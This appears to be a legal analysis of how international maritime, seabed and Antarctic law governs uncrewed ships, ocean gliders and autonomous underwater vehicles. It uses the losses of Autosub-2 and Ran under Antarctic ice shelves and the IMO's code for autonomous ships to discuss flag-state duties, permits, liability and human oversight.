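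The more serious worry now is registries that don't want to supervise. Since late 2022 a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers has grown up to carry oil from sanctioned countries. The insurer Allianz estimates that it has about 600 ships, or 17% of the world's tankers. Some registries have accepted dozens of these ships. In 2018 Gabon authorised a company based in the United Arab Emirates to run its registry, and by 2024 that registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The trade journal Lloyd's List calls countries that knowingly shelter the shadow fleet "flags of deceit".

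Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that when a state is unwilling to control its ships, other states may refuse to recognise its exclusive jurisdiction over them, although the ships keep their nationality. He thinks the tribunal in *Saiga* confused that refusal with a challenge to the ship's registration. The distinction is reasonable, and it would be useful against a registry that sold flags to autonomous ships without asking what they did. But the tribunal found no legal basis for Guinea's claim that it could refuse to recognise the *Saiga*'s right to fly its flag, which leaves little room for the theory in current law. It would also be difficult, as he acknowledges, to prove that a government is unwilling and not just incompetent.

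### Ship, equipment, installation or none of these

All of this assumes that the machine is a ship. The convention uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. Other treaties define them for their own purposes, and their definitions conflict. The 1972 collision regulations cover craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", which may exclude a robot that carries only its own sensors. The main treaty on pollution from ships counts submersibles and even fixed platforms as ships.

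In *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy argue that it is a mistake to look for one international definition of a ship. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set the conditions for granting its nationality to ships. They suggest that one of those conditions is whether the craft counts as a ship under that state's law, and that other states must accept the answer. One objection is that the convention's negotiators had crewed ships in mind and never agreed to give robots the same rights. Veal and colleagues reply that new technology is not exempt from a law merely because the law is older. They also cite a 2009 judgment in which the International Court of Justice read "commerce" in an 1858 treaty to include tourism, because general terms in a treaty of unlimited duration can change their meaning.

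This reading seems the most workable, but it depends on states deciding how to classify these vehicles. UNSW's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), on research led by Daiana Seabra Venancio, reports that some countries treat autonomous underwater vehicles as ships, some as another kind of vehicle, and some leave them out of their laws. In December 2016 the Chinese navy took a US Navy underwater vehicle from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The two governments disagreed about its legal status, and China returned it without settling the question. Even a settlement would have done little to clarify the status of private craft, because special rules protect military property.

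A fully uncrewed cargo ship of ordinary size carries goods between ports, and almost every national law would treat it as a ship. It needs a flag, which gives it the right to pass through other countries' territorial waters, protection from boarding on the high seas and, usually, a cap on its owner's liability. But it has difficulty meeting Article 94, which requires every ship to be in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, points out that the convention requires qualified and effective control but does not require the master to be on the bridge. The International Maritime Organization's non-binding code for autonomous ships, in effect since 1 July 2026, also allows a human master to work from a remote operations centre.

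A master ashore has the same duties as a master on board, including the duty under Article 98 to help people in danger at sea. Leite Neves da Luz observes that appointing a master does not satisfy this duty if the ship has no means of picking anyone up. Article 94 gives the flag state jurisdiction over the master, but if the master works in another country, the flag state needs that country's cooperation to question or arrest them. A flag state could avoid this problem by registering an uncrewed ship only if the ship is operated from the state's own territory or from a country that has agreed to help.

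Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, also questions whether a spill from such a ship would count as pollution if software alone caused it, since the convention defines pollution as something humans put into the sea. The gap looks small because the definition also covers indirect introduction. A company that sends an uncrewed tanker to sea has indirectly introduced whatever leaks out of it.

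An ocean glider is a much harder case. It is a torpedo-shaped robot, often small enough for two people to lift, that moves forward by repeatedly sinking and rising. It may spend months measuring temperature and salinity, surfacing now and then to send its data. Although it follows a planned course, currents can carry it elsewhere, as The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* notes. It could fall into any of four legal categories:

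- **A ship.** The glider has its flag state's nationality, and on the high seas other states must normally leave it alone. Most technical rules for shipping would not apply, since they typically start at 500 gross tons, but the collision regulations would, and a glider can hardly keep a lookout.
- **Equipment of another ship.** The state that answers for the glider is the flag state of the ship that launched it. This works well for a robot on a cable, and the tribunal's treatment of a ship as a unit supports it. It works badly for a glider launched from a beach, or one still at sea after its mother ship has gone home and changed flag.
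- **A research installation or research equipment.** The convention's part on marine science applies. The glider must carry markings that identify its state of registry or the international organisation it belongs to, and must have warning signals. These rules help a finder trace the glider, but they do not expressly give any state exclusive jurisdiction over it.
- **None of these.** The glider is simply somebody's property, and the owner's home state can regulate the owner. Veal and colleagues argue that such craft may still navigate beyond national jurisdiction, but they may lack the protection that a flag gives against interference by other states.

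Whether a glider counts as a ship makes little difference to the home state's power over the owner while the glider stays on the high seas. It matters more when somebody else picks the glider up, as Indonesian fishers have done with gliders that The Strategist describes as probably Chinese. If the glider is a ship with a nationality, the flag state can demand it back in the state's own name.

Venancio proposes sorting underwater vehicles into tiers by function and level of autonomy, with common rules on registration. The registration rules would solve much of the problem, but autonomy is a less promising test for legal status. Operators may steer a craft remotely to a survey site and then switch it to autonomous mode, and its status should not change at that moment, because the same people are still responsible for it.

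### What statelessness costs

A ship can be stateless because no state ever registered it, its registry struck it off, or its registration was fake. Under Article 92, a ship that sails under two flags and switches between them for convenience may also count as stateless. After Panama removed many shadow-fleet tankers from its registry in 2025 under American pressure, some of their owners signed up with companies that falsely claimed to run the registries of places such as Guyana and Sint Maarten, according to CNA's *The Shadow Fleet's New Flags Challenge Order at Sea* (2026). Those ships had papers and a painted port of registry, but no state had granted them nationality.

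Maritimes Crimes' *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?* (2026) explains that a stateless ship on the high seas has no state to protect it. Panama could sue over the *Virginia G* on behalf of an owner and crew who were not Panamanian, but nobody could do the same for a stateless ship. Other states' warships may also board it.

Whether the boarding state may also apply its own law to the ship is unsettled, and Maritimes Crimes cites the UN Office on Drugs and Crime as finding no clear answer. One theory, which the United States has followed for decades, allows any state to exercise jurisdiction over a stateless ship. The other requires a connection, such as the nationality of the crew or the beneficial owner. For an uncrewed ship, the state would have to find the owner or remote operator to establish one. If both were hidden, there might be no state with the necessary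 connection. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the first theory for uncrewed craft, though that theory would expose an honest owner with defective papers to the jurisdiction of any state whose navy came across the ship.

An unregistered small craft is not automatically stateless. Article 94 lets states leave vessels off their registers if they are too small for the usual international rules, and a state can give such craft its nationality by law. A glider's owner would still be wise to get a government document confirming the glider's nationality, because a warship's crew who find it unmarked cannot check on the spot whether a national law covers it.

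### Sponsoring a seabed operator

The convention sets out a second model for mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls the Area. A private company can mine there only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, and only if a state sponsors it. The sponsor is normally the state of the company's nationality. If another state or its nationals control the company, that state may have to sponsor it as well. A mining company therefore has less freedom to choose its sponsor than a shipowner has to choose a flag.

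No inspector can follow the machines that collect minerals from the deep seabed, so the duties of the state that sponsors the mining are a useful precedent for other systems that are out of reach. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) described these duties in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The duties cover collecting minerals, lifting them to the surface and disposing of the waste at sea, but not processing on land or shipping the minerals to shore.

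The sponsor must "ensure" that the company complies with its contract and the convention. The chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, which demands more of a sponsor for mining than for exploration because mining is riskier. The duty includes precaution, so a state that ignores plausible signs of danger breaches it even if the scientific evidence is incomplete. For example, a sponsor that knew a collecting robot sometimes misjudged its position could not wait for proof of environmental damage before acting.

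Sponsors also have direct duties. They must help the Authority supervise the company, apply the precautionary approach and best environmental practices, make sure that the company assesses its environmental impact, and make sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in the sponsor's courts. If the company has not guaranteed that it can carry out the Authority's emergency orders, the sponsor must make sure that it provides a guarantee or that the Authority gets help. The guarantee matters for a machine nobody can reach, because somebody has to show in advance that an order to stop will work.

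The chamber required the state to have laws, regulations and administrative measures that remain in force throughout the company's contract, and to keep them under review. A private agreement between the state and the company was not enough, the chamber reasoned, because outsiders cannot rely on it and may never see it. The letters that some states collect from buyers of satellites would fall short of this standard. The chamber also applied the same general duties to rich and poor sponsors, to discourage companies from setting up subsidiaries in whichever country supervised them least. Its one qualification was that precaution may demand more of states with greater scientific and technical capabilities.

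The chamber was more cautious about compensation. If a collecting robot leaves its permitted area and destroys a field of deep-sea sponges, a company that breached its obligations must pay for the actual damage. The sponsoring state pays only if it failed in its own duties and the claimant proves that this failure caused the damage. A state with reasonably appropriate laws and supervision is not liable for damage caused by the company's breach, but it can still be liable for breaching its direct duties.

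The chamber expressly rejected strict liability, as well as the argument that the sponsor should pay whatever a bankrupt company cannot. A claimant therefore gets nothing if the sponsor was diligent and the company has no money. The chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. Autonomy would widen the gap, because a claimant might have to show that better supervision would have prevented a particular action by the robot's software. That would be nearly impossible without a record of what the software did and what the regulator knew about it.

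### Impact assessment under the biodiversity agreement

The Agreement on Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction, in force since 17 January 2026, imposes a wider duty of assessment. The Convention on the Law of the Sea already required states to assess activities that might seriously harm the marine environment, "as far as practicable", and the ITLOS chamber regarded assessment as a duty under customary law too. General international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, but the new agreement adds a procedure for conducting one.

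Friedman reads the agreement as requiring states to assess the impact of autonomous ships, perhaps with more monitoring than the shipping code demands. The agreement requires a preliminary screening if a planned activity may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or if its effects are unknown or poorly understood. It requires a full assessment only if there are reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. A single glider measuring temperature would probably need neither, but a large fleet of robots working around a little-studied undersea mountain would probably need at least the screening, because little is known about the effects.

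The duty falls on the party with "jurisdiction or control" over the activity. If an uncrewed ship flies a Liberian flag and is controlled from an operations centre in Norway, that party could be Liberia, which has jurisdiction over the ship, or Norway, where its controllers work. The two governments would need to agree before the voyage which of them will do the screening. The agreement's assessment rules do not apply to vessels that a government uses only for non-commercial service, so a state research agency's glider would be exempt if it counts as a vessel, but might not be if it counts as equipment.

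## Which state answers for a system in Antarctica

When researchers from one country take a robot to Antarctica on another country's ship, both governments could claim to be in charge of it. The same problem arises when an uncrewed ship flies one state's flag but is controlled from another. Usually, the organiser's home state assesses the expedition and issues a permit, and the other states involved rely on that permit, so the work can go ahead without settling who owns the territory.

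### What the treaty settles

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, including all seven that claim territory, and by 2023 it had 56 parties (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The United States and Russia make no claim but maintain that they have a basis for one. Under Article IV, a state can join the treaty without giving up its own claim or accepting another state's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one.

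This matters for machines because their presence does not weaken a state's territorial claim. If a British submarine dives under an ice shelf that Norway claims, the dive does not challenge that claim, and Norway loses nothing by not objecting.

The Antarctic Treaty covers the area south of 60° South, including the ice shelves, which are thick sheets of ice that float on the sea but remain attached to the land. Article VI preserves states' high-seas rights within that area, so the rules on flag states still apply to ships in the Southern Ocean. It is less clear whether high-seas freedoms extend to the water under an ice shelf.

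Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty requires each party to notify the others in advance of expeditions by its ships or nationals, and of expeditions organised in or departing from its territory. One voyage can therefore require notices from several states. Giving notice does not make a state answerable for what happens, so the duplication does no harm. The article also gives the 29 states that can vote at treaty meetings, known as consultative parties, the right to send observers to inspect each other's activities.

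Article VIII of the Antarctic Treaty settles jurisdiction only for observers, scientists on exchange between expeditions or stations, and the staff who accompany them. Only their state of nationality has jurisdiction over what they do in Antarctica in the course of their work. The treaty expressly leaves open the parties' positions on jurisdiction over "all other persons in Antarctica", who include contractors, pilots, tourists and most station staff. If two states claim jurisdiction over one of these people, the states must consult each other.

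The Antarctic Treaty has no rule for machines. It has no register like the one for space objects, and a robot has no flag state as a ship does. Suppose a contractor's driverless tractor injures a visitor from another country. The contractor's state could assert jurisdiction based on the contractor's nationality, a claimant state based on its territorial claim, and the visitor's state based on the visitor's nationality. The treaty does not rank these grounds. In practice, the contractor's state would probably handle the case, because claimant states have rarely tried to prosecute foreigners and the contractor will eventually go home.

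### Courts and places without a sovereign

American courts have had to decide how laws written with countries in mind apply to places outside any country. In July 1970 Mario Escamilla, a technician at a US research station on a drifting ice island in the Arctic Ocean, shot and killed the station's leader with a defective rifle. Prosecutors tried him in Virginia, relying on a statute that extends federal criminal law to the high seas and American ships. The jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter.

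In *United States v. Escamilla* (1972), the appeals court divided evenly on whether American courts had jurisdiction, which left in place the trial judge's finding that they did. The court ordered a new trial on other grounds, and the second jury acquitted Escamilla. The court never said whether an ice island is sea, ship or land. In 1984 Congress made the question less important by extending federal criminal jurisdiction to offences by or against Americans in any place outside the jurisdiction of any nation.

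*Smith v. United States* (1993) was a claim for compensation over a death in Antarctica. John Smith, a carpenter working for a government contractor at McMurdo Station, died when he fell into a crevasse while walking on a day off. His widow sued the US government for failing to warn him adequately. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims "arising in a foreign country".

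The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that Antarctica was a foreign country for this purpose, even though it has no government. One reason was that the Act makes the government's liability depend on the law of the place where the negligence occurred, and Antarctica has no such law. Justice Stevens, dissenting, warned that the same reasoning would bar claims for negligence in outer space. It would certainly bar a claim against the government if one of its robots hit somebody at McMurdo. The ruling would not prevent a claim against a private company operating the robot, because private companies have no sovereign immunity.

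A few weeks before *Smith*, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different statute. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey*, it held that the National Science Foundation, which runs the American stations, had to follow American law on environmental assessment before burning food waste at McMurdo. Officials had made the decision in the United States, so applying American law to it raised little difficulty. That reasoning works well for autonomous machines, because the most important decisions about them (whether to deploy them, and with what software) are usually made at home.

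### Permits under the Madrid Protocol

The permit system applies the law before an activity begins. It comes from the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which the Antarctic Treaty parties signed in Madrid in 1991 and which has been in force since 1998. The protocol bans mining and requires an assessment before any activity that is subject to advance notice.

The level of assessment required depends on the activity's expected impact. If the impact is less than "minor or transitory", a preliminary check is enough. A minor or transitory impact requires an Initial Environmental Evaluation. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Environmental impact assessment key steps* allows at least five months for this. A greater impact requires a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation, which the organiser's state must circulate to the other parties for discussion. The other parties can criticise the evaluation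 but cannot veto the activity.

Each party writes these duties into its own law. In the United States, the EPA reviews assessments for private expeditions, including one that a yacht owner filed in June 2026 for a single voyage to the Antarctic Peninsula. Sweden's law, *The Antarctic Act (2006:924)* (Swedish Polar Research Secretariat, 2006), applies to Swedish citizens, companies and residents, and to foreigners on an expedition with a Swedish permit. Permit applicants must submit an impact assessment, and all except the Swedish government must provide financial security in case of an accident. Working without a permit can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison.

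Under the Swedish Act, anyone joining an expedition whose organiser is outside the Act's scope must make sure that the organiser has any permit it needs from another state. They may then do whatever that permit allows. This avoids a second assessment, but Sweden might not examine a Swedish robot at all.

The other provision requires an operation to stop immediately if it threatens unexpected damage to the environment. A station can comply within minutes, but a submarine under an ice shelf may be out of contact. The authority therefore has to ask before the dive what the vehicle will do by itself when something goes wrong.

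### Two submarines under the ice

The British research submarine Autosub-2 cost £1.5 million, according to *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (Fazackerley, 2005). In February 2005 it completed a dive under the Fimbul Ice Shelf, following a 25-kilometre route into the cavity and back, and its team sent it in again three days later.

The *JR097 Cruise Report* (Nicholls, 2005) describes the second dive. The submarine circled near the ship while the engineers checked its systems by acoustic link, and at 07:48 they sent the command to start. For about half an hour its emergency beacon sounded every ten minutes, as it should. The ship then left to do other work. When it returned, six hours after the start, the beacon was sounding once a minute, which meant that the submarine had aborted its mission. It was stationary, 14 kilometres in under the ice. Five days later the crew took another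 fix, which was within 250 metres of the first, so the submarine had probably not moved.

When a submarine aborts its mission, it floats to the surface so that it can be recovered, which is easy in open water. Autosub-2 aborted under some 200 metres of ice, and the team knew where it was but could not reach it. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* expresses the hope that the ice will one day break off, melt and release it.

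Britain clearly answered for this expedition. A public research council funded the programme, the ship was British, and under the Antarctic Act 1994 a British expedition needs a permit from the foreign ministry (FCDO). Permit holders must report on what they did and its environmental impact, using the FCDO's *Post Visit Report*. Norway claims the land behind the Fimbul Ice Shelf, but its claim did not affect who was in charge in practice.

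Ran, a seven-metre submarine belonging to the University of Gothenburg, had a more complicated status. The university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that in 2022 Ran spent 27 days under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica and travelled more than 1,000 kilometres. It returned there in early 2024 on the South Korean icebreaker *Araon*. Its operators programmed each route in advance and had no continuous contact with it under the ice. On the last planned dive, it did not appear at the meeting point.

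The *Araon* broke off its journey home to search for the underwater vehicle Ran with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. The expedition's leader, Anna Wåhlin, compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack without knowing where the haystack was. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research programme that used Ran's data, thinks the vehicle is very likely still under the Dotson Ice Shelf, which lies on a stretch of coast that no state claims.

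Sweden probably did not issue the permit for the Gothenburg team aboard the *Araon*. Polarforskningssekretariatet's *Årsredovisning 2024* (2025), the Swedish polar agency's annual report, lists one Antarctic permit for 2023, covering 12 people, the same number as on the agency's own expedition that season. The only permit for 2024 covered four people, too few for the six from Gothenburg. They most likely relied on a South Korean permit, as Swedish law allows. If so, South Korea had to assess a machine that a Swedish university owned and had programmed.

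Jurisdiction would also have been split. South Korea, as the flag state, had authority over the ship. The Swedish researchers may have counted as exchanged scientists, in which case Article VIII put them under Sweden's jurisdiction alone for their work in Antarctica.

### What the owners owed

Neither loss seems to have led to a claim or an order to remove the wreck. Near an inhabited coast, the coastal state could often demand removal under the Wreck Removal Convention. But that convention requires a coastal state, and MLAANZ's *Pollution incident would prompt Antarctic legal quandary* (2021) reports the argument that it does not apply in Antarctic waters, where no state has a generally recognised maritime zone.

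The Madrid Protocol's rules on waste offer a better basis for a duty to recover a lost robot. They require operators to remove certain items from Antarctica, including batteries, which every robotic submarine contains. But it is doubtful that a vehicle counts as waste if its owner lost it by accident and wants it back. Even if it does, a government could hardly punish the owner for failing to recover it when recovery is impossible.

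The cost therefore fell on the machines' owners and funders. A Swedish foundation had given 38 million kronor for Ran, and the insurers covered only its residual value. A large donation is paying for its successor, due in the winter of 2026–27 according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. An owner who could lose that much has a strong incentive to be careful with the machine, but that incentive does less to protect the environment, particularly if vehicles become cheap enough to abandon.

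After the inquiry into the loss of Autosub-2, a permit authority could usefully ask how a vehicle was built and maintained, and how its operators assess technical risk. Without the wreck, the board could not establish the cause. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely, and put the chance that the original fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52%, and in maintenance at 25%. The board accepted that the engineers had followed sound practice, but criticised them for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk, which it called a major management weakness.

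Two years later, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, asked experts to estimate the chance of losing the next vehicle, Autosub3, in four environments. The owner could then decide before a mission whether to accept the risk. A permit authority could ask for the same estimates, but it would also need to know how a loss would affect the surroundings, which matters less to an owner deciding whether to risk its own equipment.

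### Guidelines for aircraft without a pilot on board

The treaty parties have done more about aerial drones. In 2018 they adopted environmental guidelines for remotely piloted aircraft, which cover planning flights, avoiding disturbance to wildlife and preparing for the loss of an aircraft. A flight still needs any assessment the protocol requires, and a permit to enter a specially protected area. The guidelines are not binding, but a national authority can make compliance a condition of a permit.

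The guidelines are written for a pilot who watches the aircraft and can react when penguins start to run. An aircraft that chooses its own route over a distant colony needs to recognise the disturbance itself or stay far enough away to cause none. The guidelines do not cover underwater vehicles, which a pilot could not supervise once contact is lost.

### Annex VI and the cost of doing nothing

The parties adopted a sixth annex to the Madrid Protocol in June 2005, four months after Autosub-2 disappeared. It covers environmental emergencies, which are accidents that cause or imminently threaten significant harm to the Antarctic environment. *Liability Annex*, a British government explanation, describes the annex as a "polluter pays" mechanism. Public and private operators must take preventive measures, prepare contingency plans and respond promptly to any emergency their activities cause.

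An operator that responds properly owes nothing further under the annex, even if damage remains. If it fails to respond and another state steps in, it must reimburse that state, whether or not the original accident was its fault. If nobody responds, the operator must still pay roughly what a response would have cost. The money goes into a fund, run by the treaty's secretariat, that can reimburse states for dealing with emergencies. This prevents an operator from saving money because its accident was too remote for anyone else to clean up.

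Operators pay only up to a cap. The Swedish Act has the same structure and sets its caps in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. For an accident involving a vessel of up to 2,000 tons, the limit is SDR 1 million. Each further ton adds SDR 400 up to 30,000 tons, and less above that, so a 7,000-ton research ship would have a limit of SDR 3 million, or about $4 million. Accidents that do not involve a vessel have a flat limit of SDR 3 million. Under Swedish law, the caps do not apply if the operator acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

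A state does not have to pay for a private operator's failure if the state took appropriate measures to make the operator comply, a form of due diligence.

The annex would almost certainly not have applied to Ran, even if it had been in force, because one lost submarine is unlikely to cause significant harm. The annex also requires only reasonable measures, and none were left after the search failed, so a payment based on the cost of the missing response would be nothing, or close to it. The annex works for a fuel spill that an operator could have contained but chose to leave. It provides very little for a machine that nobody can reach, because it charges for the response somebody should have made, not for the damage itself.

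Annex VI is not in force because all 28 states that were consultative parties in 2005 have to approve it. Ecolex's *Annex VI to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* lists 13 that had done so by May 2016, but the list is incomplete. Türkiye ratified the annex on 6 October 2025, according to *Annex VI to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Colombia had ratified it in 2020. Neither is a consultative party, so their approvals do not count toward the 28.

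Some governments are probably reluctant to accept more liability. Some also consider parts of the text too ambiguous to enforce, though others disagree. In 2023 the parties agreed to compare how they were putting it into national law. CMI's *Working Paper on Liability for Environmental Emergencies in Antarctic Waters* (2023), from an international association of maritime lawyers, finds it unclear whether shipowners could also rely on the general conventions that limit their liability.

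States do not have to wait for the last approval to make operators liable. Under Sweden's Act, an operator that fails to respond must already reimburse whoever does the work. The government was left to decide the starting date only for the duty to pay when nobody responds.

### Whether inspection works

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets observers enter all areas of Antarctica and inspect the stations and equipment there at any time, without the consent of the state they are inspecting. Few other treaties between rival powers allow so much access, and the parties agreed to it at the height of the Cold War.

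Consultative parties rarely use their right to inspect. They have carried out several dozen inspection missions since the early 1960s, about one a year, on a continent that now has some 70 research stations. A mission usually visits several stations. In February 2020, for example, an American team inspected an Italian station, a South Korean one and the site where China was building another. Many parties cannot spare the ships or aircraft needed to reach the stations, so a few well-equipped states carry out many of the inspections.

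Inspection works reasonably well for stations. Observers can check for weapons and see how the staff store fuel and handle waste. The inspected state can comment on the report before it goes to the other parties. A critical report is embarrassing, but nobody can order the station to change anything.

Ships are harder to inspect because observers may board one only where it is loading or unloading cargo or people in Antarctica. They may never get the chance to board a ship that only surveys at sea. Walters (2025) reports on Russian oil and gas surveys in the Southern Ocean by the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, which members of the British parliament regard as prospecting in breach of the mining ban. Even boarding the ship might not show whether they are right, since the protocol permits scientific research on minerals, and research and prospecting use the same seismic equipment.

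An underwater robot is open to inspection mostly while it is on deck or in a station's workshop. Under the Swedish Act, a permit holder must give observers the information and documents they need, but only on land, on an ice shelf, or aboard a ship or aircraft at a landing or loading place. If Ran's team held a Swedish permit, an observer who met the team in one of those places could have had grounds to ask for the planned route and abort settings. The hull would have revealed very little about what the submarine would do under the ice.

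## Licensing and supervising a system that no one can board

Anyone reviewing the route and abort settings of the underwater vehicle Ran had to do so before it dived under the Antarctic ice. Regulators face the same problem with satellites and uncrewed ships. They can refuse permission until the operator has met every condition, but after launch or departure, a new condition is useful only if the machine can still receive and carry out commands.

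Because no one can board the machine, its licence has to settle five matters in advance. The operator needs a way to command the machine, and the machine needs a safe state to enter when the link fails. Someone has to keep records of what it does. The operator must be able to dispose of it at the end of its life, and there must be insurance or other money to pay for damage.

### Why these conditions cannot wait

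Most other forms of control depend on the command link, as Galaxy 15 showed. An operator can reduce the risk of losing that link by fitting a second receiver that shares no power supply or software with the first, but only before launch.

Every communication link fails sometimes, so the machine also needs instructions for when it loses contact. The right instruction depends on the surroundings. Floating upwards is safe in open water, but it trapped Autosub-2 under the ice. Stopping a ship's engines is usually a safe choice in mid-ocean but a bad one in a busy strait.

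Investigators may never recover the machine, as happened with Autosub-2, and any log kept only on board would be lost with it. A regulator should therefore ask how much of the log the operator will receive during the mission.

Satellite disposal depends on fuel that the operator must set aside years earlier. In 2012 the American company Dish agreed to retire its satellite EchoStar-7 to an orbit about 300 kilometres above the geostationary belt. In 2022 Dish found that the satellite had too little fuel left, and abandoned it about 122 kilometres above the belt. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, settled the case in 2023 for $150,000, its first penalty over space debris. By then nobody could have raised the satellite any further. Regular checks on the remaining fuel might have prompted Dish to retire it in time.

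Insurance has to be in place early because an operator may have no money by the time somebody makes a claim. But a liability policy pays for damage from a collision, not for the staff who work to prevent one. When the satellite company OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, it had 74 satellites in orbit that still needed people to control them. The British government and the Indian group Bharti bought the company, so the control rooms stayed open. American law requires insurance for launch and re-entry, but not for the years in between.

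### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has written rules on several of these matters for cargo ships. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted as resolution MSC.595(111), took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, so it binds a ship only if the flag state applies it. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships where practicable. The code does not cover warships or government ships on non-commercial service.

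Suppose a Norwegian company wants to run an uncrewed container ship under the Liberian flag from a remote operations centre in Bergen. It first describes which functions the software will perform, who will supervise them and from where. It also defines the ship's "operational envelope", meaning the sea areas, weather, traffic and radio coverage in which the ship can operate safely. Liberia, or an inspection body acting for it, reviews the design, risk assessment and test results. If satisfied, it issues one certificate for the ship and another for the centre.

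DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that a centre needs certification from the flag administration of each ship it operates. If the Bergen centre ran ships under three flags, three governments would have to approve it. A flag state such as Liberia has no enforcement jurisdiction in Bergen, so its inspectors cannot force their way into the office, but it can withhold the certificate if the company keeps them out.

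After the first certificate, the code calls for an additional survey whenever a ship undergoes major modifications. These may include an update that could affect the security or stability of the ship's software, or any change to the list of approved centres. If the ship changes flag, its certificate lapses, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. A lax registry could still issue one without checking the ship carefully, which is the same weakness that the shadow fleet exploits.

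### A master who may be ashore

A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whether software, remote operators or a crew is running it. The master may work from a remote operations centre if no one is on board, but must otherwise be on the ship. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time.

The software has less freedom than the word "autonomous" suggests. It may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not use or change the plan until the master has approved it. It must alert the master if conditions require departing from the plan. Anyone controlling navigation must be able to override the system immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it. An override that runs through faulty software may fail along with it.

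On a long voyage, the centre in Bergen might hand the ship over to one in Singapore at the end of a shift. If the handover went wrong, both centres might send commands, or each might assume that the other was keeping watch. The code therefore allows only one location to control the ship at a time, and requires displays in the centre and on the ship to show which one. The incoming master must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

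Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those the existing seafarers' convention requires, plus training in remote operation. IMO intends to write binding standards for their training later. Until then, each flag state must judge how well experience on a bridge prepares someone to supervise a ship remotely.

### Lost links, logs and rescue

When an autonomous ship can no longer stay within its operational envelope, for example because it has lost contact, it should enter a "fallback state" chosen in advance. The code does not prescribe a particular state, which could be slowing down, holding position or dropping anchor, depending on where the ship is. The designer must show that the chosen state avoids harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and must be able to test it. Some ships will need several independent fallback states because no single one is safe everywhere.

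The code also requires a separate mechanism that can cut off the operations centre if an intruder breaks into it, because a fallback triggered only by a lost signal would not protect against an intruder who kept transmitting. Once the centre is cut off, the ship enters a fallback state or accepts control from another secure location. Operators may reconnect the first centre only after checking that it is safe.

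The reliability of the link is less certain. The code requires it to survive any single failure, but some delegates thought the text neglected the capacity of the networks, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. If hundreds of ships shared one satellite service, an outage could send them all into their fallback states at once. A flag state that assessed each ship separately might miss that risk.

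The ship's systems must log enough to reconstruct its operation, including decisions made by software and commands from shore. Operators must keep this data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag state and accident investigators on request. Thirty days is enough for a collision, which is noticed at once, but may be too short for a slow leak, or for damage to a seabed cable that its owner traces to a particular ship months later. A flag state can demand a longer period, and probably should for a ship with no human witnesses.

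Rescue is the hardest of the master's traditional duties to perform from shore. Under the code, each ship needs a plan for helping people in distress, with rescue equipment that works without a crew. Survivors must have somewhere safe to stay on board and a way to talk to the operations centre, so an owner who leaves out living quarters to save money will still have to provide some form of shelter. Climbing aboard a high-sided ship is difficult even when a crew helps, and an injured or exhausted swimmer may be unable to use the equipment alone.

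### Whether the person in charge can do anything

Leite Neves da Luz warns that the arrangement could produce a "capability gap", in which the master is easy to name but lacks the information, time, authority or controls needed to do the job. For example, a master who receives a warning ten seconds before a collision is formally in command but has little time to act. This differs from the responsibility gap that lawyers often worry about, in which nobody answers for what a machine did.

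The danger is greatest when one centre runs many ships. The code requires alerts to be sorted by ship and lets operators delegate them to colleagues, but it sets no limit on how many ships one centre may handle. Leite Neves da Luz wants the trial period to include attempted overrides under time pressure, competing alerts from several ships, and software updates that change who does what. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than a count of voyages without accidents, which seems right because an uneventful voyage shows only that nobody needed to intervene.

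The code defines an autonomous process as one that determines its own actions without human intervention, yet it requires human oversight and control. Friedman, who was working from an advanced draft, raises the more basic objection that this is contradictory, and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She also asks whether a remote operations centre could itself be automated, leaving two computers to communicate with each other.

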